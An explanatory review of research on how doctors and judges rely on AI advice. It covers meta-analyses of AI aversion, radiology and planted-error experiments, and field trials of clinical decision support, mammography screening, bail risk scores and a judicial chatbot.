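The meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025) combines 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It tests the idea that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment. The average effect favoured AI when both conditions were met (d = 0.27) and humans otherwise (d = −0.50).

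The measure d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.50 means that a randomly chosen rating of the human option would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI option about 64% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. With an effect of 0.27, the AI option's rating would be higher about 58% of the time.

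The supplement breaks the results down further. This table shows the averages after the removal of eight outliers, with the range in which about 80% of new studies should fall:

| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 (−0.14 to 0.67) | −0.43 (−0.67 to −0.19) |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 (−1.12 to 0.17) | −0.36 (−0.87 to 0.15) |

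Only one of these ranges lies entirely on one side of zero. In the other three cells, a new study could find a preference in either direction. The two conditions therefore explain the averages much better than they predict any single result. They still did better than the alternatives. Classifying tasks by how much logic or emotion they involve did not significantly predict when people would prefer AI.

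Only one cell has a consistent result, with people preferring humans even though the AI seems more capable. That cell may be the most relevant to medicine and the courts. More medical decisions will fall into it as AI gets better at diagnosis, and defendants can reasonably demand attention to their own circumstances however accurate a tool is. But most participants were not professionals deciding about others, and a patient's wish for personal care is different from a doctor's opinion of a second reading.

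A second meta-analysis, the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, reports that people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but showed no significant preference when they only evaluated it. For example, people were more likely to adopt a health plan from a human than from an AI, but rated AI plans just as highly when they did not have to act. The preference for human advice was weaker when the decision had little personal relevance.

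The 2025 meta-analysis partly supports this, finding that appreciation was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. The radiologists, by contrast, rated AI advice lower but appear to have followed it just as much. One likely reason is that the health plans would have affected the participants' own lives, while the radiologists were diagnosing strangers. The radiologists also could not decline the advice before seeing it. Consumer research is therefore a poor guide to what doctors will do, even when it measures behaviour.

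### Dislike of AI or favouritism towards people

A gap between two labels has two possible causes. People may mark advice down because it comes from AI, or mark it up because it comes from a person. An experiment with only these two labels can't tell the difference, but adding a group that sees the advice without any label might. Here are invented average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Human label | No label | AI label |
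|---|---|---|---|
| People dislike AI | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| People favour humans | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The gap between the human and AI labels is half a point in both rows. Only the middle column shows where it comes from.

Even this comparison can mislead, because people who see no label may assume that a doctor wrote the advice. They would then rate it like advice with the human label, and favouritism towards doctors would look like dislike of AI. Researchers would need to ask participants who they thought had written the advice.

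Reis and colleagues found that people preferred a doctor alone to a doctor with AI. This could reflect dislike of AI, or people may value advice less when a human did only part of the work. Comparing a doctor with AI to a doctor with a rule-based tool separates these explanations better, because both options include a doctor and a computer. Favouritism towards humans cannot easily explain the difference between these options, so the difference suggests a small dislike of AI specifically.

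Researchers can also compare the weight people give to advice with the weight it deserves. Suppose human and AI advice are equally accurate and both deserve a weight of 0.5. Giving the human advice 0.5 and the AI advice 0.35 would suggest dislike of AI, while giving them 0.65 and 0.5 would suggest favouritism towards humans. In the photograph experiment, people gave too little weight to both sources, so they favoured their own first guess most.

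What a hospital should do depends on whether doctors undervalue AI or overvalue colleagues. If they undervalue AI, the hospital loses the benefit of good software and can look for ways to reduce the aversion. If they overvalue colleagues, they may accept a colleague's mistake that they would have caught in a machine's output, and persuading them to trust AI more would not fix that. The radiologists in the 2021 experiment rated advice higher when it was labelled as human, by about the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong. Because no group saw the advice without a label, we can't tell whether they underrated the AI or overrated the supposed colleague.

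## Experiments that give clinicians right and wrong advice

Other experiments vary the advice itself instead of its label. Researchers choose cases whose answers they know and give doctors advice that is right in some cases and wrong in others. They can then count how often doctors reject right advice (under-reliance) and accept wrong advice (over-reliance).

The measured effect of wrong advice depends on what the researchers compare it with. Suppose doctors get 60% of cases right alone, 80% with right advice and 50% with wrong advice. Wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 10 percentage points compared with no advice, but by 30 points compared with right advice. Some well-known experiments report only the difference between right and wrong advice.

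### Radiologists and an AI better than most of them

The most detailed evidence of under-reliance comes from an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, which Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues describe in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. They used X-rays from 324 past Stanford patients to estimate the chance of various chest conditions. Sometimes they saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used. Some radiologists judged the same patients with and without the AI, usually at least two weeks apart.

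The AI in this experiment was a real image-reading program, and its errors were its own rather than planted by the researchers. The answer key was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the participants. The researchers calculated that an ideal combination of the AI's estimate and a radiologist's would reach 0.88.

On average, seeing the AI's output shrank the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%, but it brought their estimates no closer to the answer key. Seeing the patient's clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

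Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and got worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. Radiologists who had been unsure also improved with the AI, while those who had been confident that nothing was wrong got worse.

A low opinion of the AI does not explain this. The researchers had shown participants how well it performed, along with 50 example cases. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought it was inaccurate and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice.

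### Underweighting and double counting

Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model of how people revise a probability. It uses odds, which are the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

log odds with AI = b × log(AI evidence) + d × log odds without AI

The AI evidence is the factor by which the AI's output changes the odds. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would give full weight to both the AI evidence (b = 1) and their own opinion (d = 1), and would count only what the AI added to their own reading. The radiologists gave their own opinion nearly full weight (d = 0.88) but gave the AI evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved (b = 0.26), which the researchers call automation neglect.

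The radiologists also treated the AI's output as independent of their own reading, although both were based largely on the same X-ray. The same error, called correlation neglect, can lead a judge to count a defendant's record twice.

Two hypothetical patients show how these mistakes interact. One person in ten has the condition. For patient A, the AI has detected evidence that is entirely new to the radiologist, while for patient B it is reacting to a faint shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account. The calculation rounds d to 1.

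| Estimated chance of the condition | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 40% | 10% |
| AI | 2% | 30% |
| Correct combination | 11% | 10% |
| Radiologist with AI (b = 0.26) | 30% | 14% |
| Radiologist who gives the AI full weight (b = 1) but still double counts | 11% | 30% |

The radiologist adjusts the estimate for patient A in the right direction but not far enough. For patient B, the AI's advice makes the estimate worse, and the radiologist should not change it. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more would correct the first estimate but make the second even worse.

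Underweighting alone could not have produced the losses in the experiment. A person who gives good evidence too little weight still moves towards the right answer, so the evidence can only help. The losses are therefore the main evidence for double counting, and only the version of the model with both underweighting and double counting reproduced them. Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether radiologists might report the higher of the two probabilities, perhaps for fear of missing something. That would not explain why they lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent.

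The estimates describe the radiologists as a group, but individual results varied, and about 48% did better with the AI. The answer key is based on expert opinion, but the results held when the researchers built it in other ways, such as by leaving out ambiguous cases. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which reanalysed the same data alongside its own experiment, also found that people gave AI advice too little weight.

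Because of these mistakes, the best policy in the study was to send most patients to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and very few to a radiologist with AI. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, many more patients would have been better off with both.

### The early GPT-4 trials

In late 2023, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases, and let half of the doctors use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, however, scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

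The trial can't establish that doctors ignored good advice, although many people interpreted it that way, because the doctors decided what to ask and the researchers did not control the model's answers. A doctor who typed in half of the case may have received a poor answer and been right to reject it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a modest improvement in a later trial of GPT-4, in which doctors received information about patients in stages.

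These trials are now mainly of historical interest, since both the models and doctors' experience with them have changed, but the question they raised is still open. In an August 2026 essay, Emanuel and colleagues argue that where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better than doctors working with AI, according to Medical Economics. The radiology experiment gives this some support. But in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025) found that students using a language model were more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the model alone.

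### Planted errors

Researchers who study over-reliance usually insert the errors themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but accuracy still fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

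Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from a language model's mistakes. The 44 physicians in their 2025 trial, all registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what these models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. The researchers offered half of the physicians the model's unaltered recommendations and inserted serious errors into three of the six offered to the rest.

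About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the altered advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a margin of error from about 8 to 20 points. If the difference came entirely from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

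The trial had no group without advice, so nobody knows how much of this loss came from flawed advice misleading the doctors and how much from their not having correct advice. An earlier trial by the same team suggests that AI could help a lot. According to LUMS, the university in Lahore where Qazi works, 58 physicians averaged 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources. The two trials are not directly comparable, but the doctors who received flawed advice in half of their cases may still have done better overall than they would have without AI.

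Other research does indicate harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed diagnostic accuracy well below its level without advice. Right recommendations raised accuracy substantially.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Doctors in these experiments had to use their medical knowledge to spot errors. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) instead gave physicians evidence that the AI was wrong and tested whether they learned from it. Across two experiments, 223 physicians treated fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of each physician's 60 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the classification was meaningless. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and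 immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

| | Drug works equally for all (105 physicians) | Drug does nothing (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Correct rating of effectiveness (0 to 100) | 50 | 0 |
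| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47.2 |

Physicians followed the classification in both experiments, though not completely, and came to believe the drug worked better for patients labelled highly sensitive.

In the first experiment, the physicians' own treatment choices made the classification look right. At the average rates of treatment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover and only 14 of the others, because more of the first group got an effective drug. To detect this, a physician would have had to compare the two groups separately for treated and untreated patients, but the "highly sensitive" group had only about three untreated patients.

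That excuse does not apply to the second experiment. In both groups, about 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, yet the groups' ratings of the drug differed slightly more than in the first experiment. The groups also differed in how many patients took the drug and then recovered, about 16 in one and 8 in the other. The physicians seem to have counted these cases and neglected the patients who recovered without the drug. This common mistake in judging cause and effect also led them to rate a useless drug as moderately effective.

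In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues measured the physicians' attitudes to AI in general and how reliable they thought this system was. They found that neither predicted how strongly the system's classification influenced treatment.

Participants knew only the label, the treatment and the outcome, with no patient history to suggest that a label might be wrong. They were also not told whether anyone had tested the AI, and doctors usually have good reason to assume that an established classification is sound. People told that a system is experimental might pay more attention to the outcomes.

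### Would a colleague's mistake do the same damage?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to Qazi and colleagues that wrong information from any source has this effect. If so, the trial shows that bad advice misleads doctors, but not that they trust machines more than other sources.

Some evidence suggests that wrong advice can mislead people even when they don't think it comes from an AI. In the 2021 chest X-ray experiment, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy whether they thought it came from an AI or an experienced radiologist. Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier drug experiments with members of the public, apparently without describing the classification as the work of an AI.

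To settle the matter, an experiment would also have to give some doctors the same planted errors, in the same words, but attribute them to a human colleague. A third group would get no advice. Suppose doctors without advice score 70% on the altered cases, and those who receive the errors from an AI score 55%. If doctors who receive the errors from a colleague also score 55%, Zwaan and colleagues are right. If they score 65%, two-thirds of the harm depended on the advice coming from a machine.

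Even this design would miss a possible difference in how the advice is worded. A language model can write a fluent, confident case for a wrong diagnosis, while a colleague who is guessing may sound unsure. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent language increases over-reliance, but reports no study that had tested this directly. To test it, researchers would have to vary the wording as well as the label.

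The reply is a good objection to the term "automation bias", but it is much less reassuring about the tools themselves. A hospital that installs one adds a new source of errors, and the same error can reach every doctor who sees a similar patient.

### Both errors in the same doctors

The same doctor can under-rely and over-rely on advice, because the two errors occur in different cases. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured both in 46 physicians, who answered questions alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the physician adopted the advice 64.3% of the time. When the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the physician kept the first answer 64.6% of the time. In these cases, physicians therefore rejected right advice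 and accepted wrong advice at almost the same rate, a little over one time in three.

Although these rates are equal, under-reliance would lose about twice as many correct decisions as over-reliance, because right advice was much more common than wrong advice. This estimate assumes that the model was right 84% of the time whatever the physician first thought. Under that assumption, the published rates give about the observed accuracy. In 1,000 decisions, physicians who followed the model's advice would correct 158 wrong answers and change 40 right answers to wrong ones. Another 87 answers would stay wrong because physicians rejected right advice.

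Physicians were also poor at telling which advice to follow. When the model's answer came with a supporting citation, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without one. But when the advice was wrong, they kept their own correct answer only 35% of the time with a citation, compared with 92% without one. The citation mostly made them more willing to change their answers, whether the advice was right or wrong.

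In the ALLIANCE trial, over-reliance was by far the more common error. Knitza and colleagues gave three written cases of rare rheumatic diseases to 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, only about a quarter of whom were rheumatologists. One group used Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical use. The other group could use any resource except language models, according to the trial's registration on Syfrah.

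| | With Prof. Valmed | With ordinary resources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first-choice diagnosis before using any help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis afterwards | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Prof. Valmed made the physicians faster but no more accurate than an ordinary search did. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that the tool alone got 33.3% right, the same as the physicians who used it. An exploratory analysis found substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance. Average confidence among the tool's users rose from 39% to 57%, which widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from 17 points to 24. Only 36% said it was easy to fix mistakes when using the tool.

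These physicians may have relied on the AI more than the radiologists did because a doctor who gets about one in five cases right has little reason to defend a first guess. The radiologists were reading X-rays in their own specialty. Time may also matter. Roemer and colleagues report that the medical students who outperformed their language model took an average of 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for students without it. They may have used the extra time to check its suggestions, although their tool and cases differed from the physicians'.

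ALLIANCE compared many doctors but only three diseases. Recruiting another thousand physicians would not show how the tool performs on a fourth.

### Written cases and real errors

Researchers usually plant errors far more often than errors would occur in a tool that a hospital would consider using. The advice was wrong for 30% of the later mammograms in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, and for half of the cases in one group of Qazi and colleagues' trial. They do this to get enough errors to study, but the overall damage depends on how often errors occur. If the most experienced mammogram readers responded to advice the same way at every error rate, their accuracy would be about 71% when the advice was wrong 30% of the time and about 80% when it was wrong 5% of the time.

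Doctors who rarely see an error may stop looking for one, which would make each error more dangerous. The rates of over-reliance in these experiments could therefore be lower than they would be with a very reliable tool, even though the total harm the experiments suggest is too high.

Researchers may also be wrong about which answer is correct. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) first measured over-reliance at 15.6%, using the original labels for 50 images. The figure was 7.8% with labels from independent radiologists and only the 27 unambiguous images. The original labels were wrong on five of those 27, so some participants who seemed to have followed the AI into an error had been right to agree with it, and others who seemed to have been right had accepted a mistake. All the remaining over-reliance involved disease that the AI had missed.

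Getting a written case wrong has no consequences for anyone, but this may affect participants' effort less than one might expect, at least when radiologists read scans. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues were about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients, and offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. The lack of consequences probably matters more when doctors are unsure about the AI's suggestion. In a clinic, they can examine the patient again, order a test or ask a colleague, and would have caught some of the errors made in these experiments.

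## Randomized trials in working clinics and courts

A field trial tests AI advice in ordinary work rather than on written cases. Researchers randomly assign which doctors, judges or cases get the advice, then compare what happens to real people. The tool makes errors at its usual rate, and the professionals using it have other patients or cases waiting.

In trials in working clinics and courts, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so researchers have to judge decisions partly by their outcomes. Outcomes are an imperfect measure, because a patient may recover after a wrong diagnosis or get worse after a right one.

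Researchers testing AI advice often randomise clinicians or judges instead of patients or cases, because people can learn from a tool and apply the lessons to cases they handle without it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI system that checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Among clinicians who had the system, the share of visits that set off a serious alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, apparently because they had learned to avoid the mistakes behind the alerts. If each clinician's patients had been randomised instead, those seen without AI would have benefited too, and the trial would have understated the AI's benefit.

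This makes each patient less informative, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. The usual correction is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of patients per clinician, and the ICC (intraclass correlation) measures how alike outcomes are among the same clinician's patients. The planners of a later trial at Penda assumed about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, so 9,000 patients would count as only 6,000 independent ones. That implies an ICC of about 0.006, so even a slight resemblance can reduce the effective sample size by a third.

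### A language model in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. The participants were 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to review their notes as they worked. It showed green for no concerns, yellow for minor ones and red for critical ones. The other 51 used the same records system without AI Consult.

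The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, and the main analysis covers 9,347. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned hospital care, and harms such as a missed diagnosis. Family physicians who did not know which group each patient was in decided which events counted as treatment failure.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). These raw counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, slightly in favour of care without AI. Adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers changed the odds ratio to 0.77, which favours AI. The adjusted ratio's margin of error runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a difference.

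Adjustment can reverse a result when the two groups work in different places. Here is an invented trial in two clinics, one of which has sicker patients:

| | Clinic with sicker patients | Other clinic | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures with AI | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) |
| Failures without AI | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

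AI does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where treatment fails more often. The real groups were similarly uneven. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of patients in the AI group and 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the AI group and 13% of the others. This imbalance is a likely reason for the reversal, though the adjustment also allowed for differences between officers.

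The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is fragile because researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other group, a gap four times as large as the difference in failures. The estimates favoured AI in 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, which makes this agreement weaker support for AI.

The trial was also too small to reliably detect the likely effect. It was designed to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. The adjusted estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

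### What officers did with red alerts

A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the AI's red alerts. They rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases, mostly so in 424, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. They were neutral about the other 40. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's response justified in only 284 cases.

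If the panel was right, these figures show under-reliance on a large scale. Of the 232 alerts that officers rejected outright, at most 82 were ones the panel did not rate as sound, so at least 150 were sound. If all 195 cases of full agreement were justified, the panel approved of only 89 of the other 805 responses.

The panel may have been too strict, though. It worked from records, while the officer was with the patient and may have known that the patient could not afford a test or had already tried the suggested drug. Consultations lasted a median of 11 minutes, so an officer may also have had good reason to follow only the most important part of an alert. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. Her account suggests that some of the unused advice was correct but not worth acting on.

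Agweyu and colleagues measured only the effect of making the AI available to officers, who were free to ignore its advice and were offered no extra incentives to use it. The effect of following all of its sound advice could be larger.

### Better notes, similar outcomes

The same trial found clear improvements in the officers' written work. In 2,000 reviewed visits, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high with AI for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. Notes were also more complete. But officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be in what they wrote rather than in what they did for the patient.

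The earlier study by Korom and colleagues, which covered 39,849 visits, also found fewer errors in the records but no significant difference in patient outcomes. Physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI. Later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it. The study was not randomised, so the clinicians in the two groups may have differed from the start. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes the model, or for Penda.

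Diagnostic errors fell by one for every 18 visits, or about 55 per 1,000. If one in 20 of those errors would have led to treatment failure within two weeks, avoiding them would prevent about 3 failures per 1,000 patients, which is well within the range that the later trial could not rule out. A large improvement in diagnosis could therefore produce almost no visible change in outcomes.

Most errors in primary care probably do little immediate harm. In University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, points out that many primary care patients have conditions that get better without much treatment. Some benefits also take longer than 14 days to appear. Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose who she thought had a cold. She listened to his heart because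 of a yellow alert about his heart rate, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert she would have sent him home, and he might still have counted as a successful treatment two weeks later.

The treatment-failure result is therefore poor evidence that the advice was useless, though none of this proves that patients benefited. AI Consult is also easier to justify because it cost only about $0.04 per patient, and patients' antibiotics cost about $0.15 less on average in the AI group.

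### Breast screening with the score in view

Imaging trials can measure success more directly because further tests show whether a suspected cancer is real. The largest in breast screening, the Swedish MASAI trial, randomised 105,934 women. The same 16 radiologists read scans from both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read.

Without AI, two radiologists read every scan. With AI, the software scored each scan from 1 to 10, and only those scoring 10 went to two radiologists. The score was visible from the start, but the software's marks on suspicious regions appeared only when the radiologist turned them on after a first look. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that they wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected a low score to discourage false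 alarms and a high one to make radiologists look harder.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report the screening results, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, add the final results after two years of follow-up:

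| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. The researchers chose this outcome because it includes cancers that the radiologists missed. The AI group had 0.88 times as many interval cancers as the comparison group, with a margin of error from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to count AI as no worse if it caused at most 20% more interval cancers, and the top of the margin, 18% more, was just within that limit. Lund University's *AI support in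 breast cancer screening* reports fewer missed cancers, 82 compared with 93, but a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance.

The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, which was 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without. It would rise even if none of the extra cancers would ever have harmed anyone. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found afterwards. Many of the other 65 may be cancers that a later screening would have caught, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. The rest may be overdiagnosis. Reassuringly, most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and the lowest-grade non-invasive kind did not increase. But as *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, the trial's outcomes did not include overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

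The radiologists used their own judgment as well as the scores. The software flagged roughly the top 1% of scans as extra high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Lång and colleagues counted 490 such flags in the first 80,000 women. Radiologists recalled 189 of the flagged women, and 136 of those recalled had cancer.

The radiologists overrode the other 301 flags. Recalling all of these women too could have increased false alarms in the AI group by almost half, from 617 to as many as 918. It might also have found some cancers early, so judging the overrides requires knowing how many of the 301 women later developed cancer. The trial shows that the whole arrangement worked well with radiologists who rejected most of the strongest warnings, but not which part helped most, because the AI group differed in its scores, its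 marks and the number of readers.

Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could still grow as radiologists get used to the software. So far, the radiologists may have become better at using it. Detection was 20% higher with AI among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest this change could reflect practice and growing trust, but it could also be due to chance.

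Other studies suggest that the benefit depends on how a clinic uses the AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a study in which replacing one of two radiologists with AI left the number of cancers found about the same. In a Korean study of clinics where one radiologist reads each scan, AI support raised cancer detection by 13.8%. *Augmentation or erosion?* also reports a randomised trial of software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. Among 685 patients, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 54.8% of those examined with the software and 40.4% of those examined without it. The gain was mostly in small growths, and the trial did not measure whether fewer patients developed bowel cancer.

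### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

In Dane County, researchers randomised cases instead of judges, so the judge received the PSA printout in some cases and ruled without it in others. A judge who sees the scores in some cases could learn to guess them in others, which would make the PSA's effect look smaller. Imai and colleagues published the first analysis of the 1,891 cases and found little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

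The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendations about 70% of the time, but most of that agreement would have occurred even if the judge had never seen a recommendation, so the figure does not measure reliance. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compares the recommendations with the decisions made without the printout. In 54.1% of those cases, the judge ordered a signature bond and the PSA would have recommended one too.

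Measuring errors is harder because of selective labels: nobody can observe whether a defendant who got cash bail would have caused trouble (missed court or committed a crime) on a signature bond. Randomisation gets around this problem when the aim is only to compare the two groups. Here is an invented trial with 1,000 cases in each:

| | Judge alone | Judge with PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no trouble | 560 | 590 |
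| Signature bond, trouble | 140 | 150 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 260 |

Because defendants were assigned at random, the number who would cause no trouble on a signature bond, N, is about the same in both groups. The judge alone orders needless cash bail N − 560 times, and the judge with the PSA does so N − 590 times. The PSA therefore prevents 30 needless orders whatever N is, but it also leads to 10 more signature bonds that go wrong.

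In the real trial, the PSA did not significantly change the judge's errors. This fits Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But the trial does not rule out an effect, since a small improvement could easily go undetected in fewer than 2,000 cases.

The researchers also estimated how the PSA would have done alone, although no defendant's bail was decided that way. They found it harsher than the judge. In the cases decided without the printout, the judge ordered cash bail about 25% of the time, while the PSA would have recommended it about 37% of the time if the two agreed in 70% of cases. In 20.7% of the cases decided without the printout, the judge ordered a signature bond where the PSA would have recommended cash bail.

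This finding reflects Dane County's grid as much as the PSA's predictions, since a higher cutoff would have turned the same predictions into more lenient recommendations. Cash bail also does not always mean jail, because some defendants can pay. Still, if the county had let the grid make these decisions, it would have required cash bail from many more people, so the judge's freedom to override the grid mattered a good deal in this court.

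### An assistant for judges in Pakistan

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, ran a much larger trial of a different kind of tool. JudgeGPT is a chatbot that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes before it answers. It helps with research and drafting and does not produce a risk score. The researchers randomised 1,559 trial judges from 118 courts into three groups:

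| | Judges | JudgeGPT | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law |
| Comparison | 182 | No | Technology and law |

Targeted training greatly increased judges' use of JudgeGPT. Judges who received it logged in about 56 times on average and sent about 212 prompts, compared with 10 logins and 25 prompts for judges who had the tool but only general training. The training also shifted their use towards improving and summarising text and away from open-ended legal questions, where invented law is a greater danger and answers take longer to check.

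Most prompts asked for information, but in about one in five, judges delegated something closer to the decision itself, asking JudgeGPT to assess the right outcome, supply the reasoning or write an order without much guidance. The logs do not show whether the judges accepted the answers.

In the best-known result, courts resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%, in a district with median exposure, where about 20% of judges had received the tool and targeted training early. The judges did not report longer hours or heavier workloads.

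The evidence for this result is weaker than the size of the trial suggests. Court records give only district totals, so the researchers could not compare individual judges' output across the three groups. Instead, they compared districts where more judges trained in March 2024 with districts where fewer did, using only one year of later data. The general-training and comparison groups did not start their courses until 2025. Participants were randomly selected to train early, but judges had volunteered for the programme, and more may have volunteered in some districts than in others. Mehmood and colleagues found that the districts looked similar before the training, and the result held up in several statistical checks.

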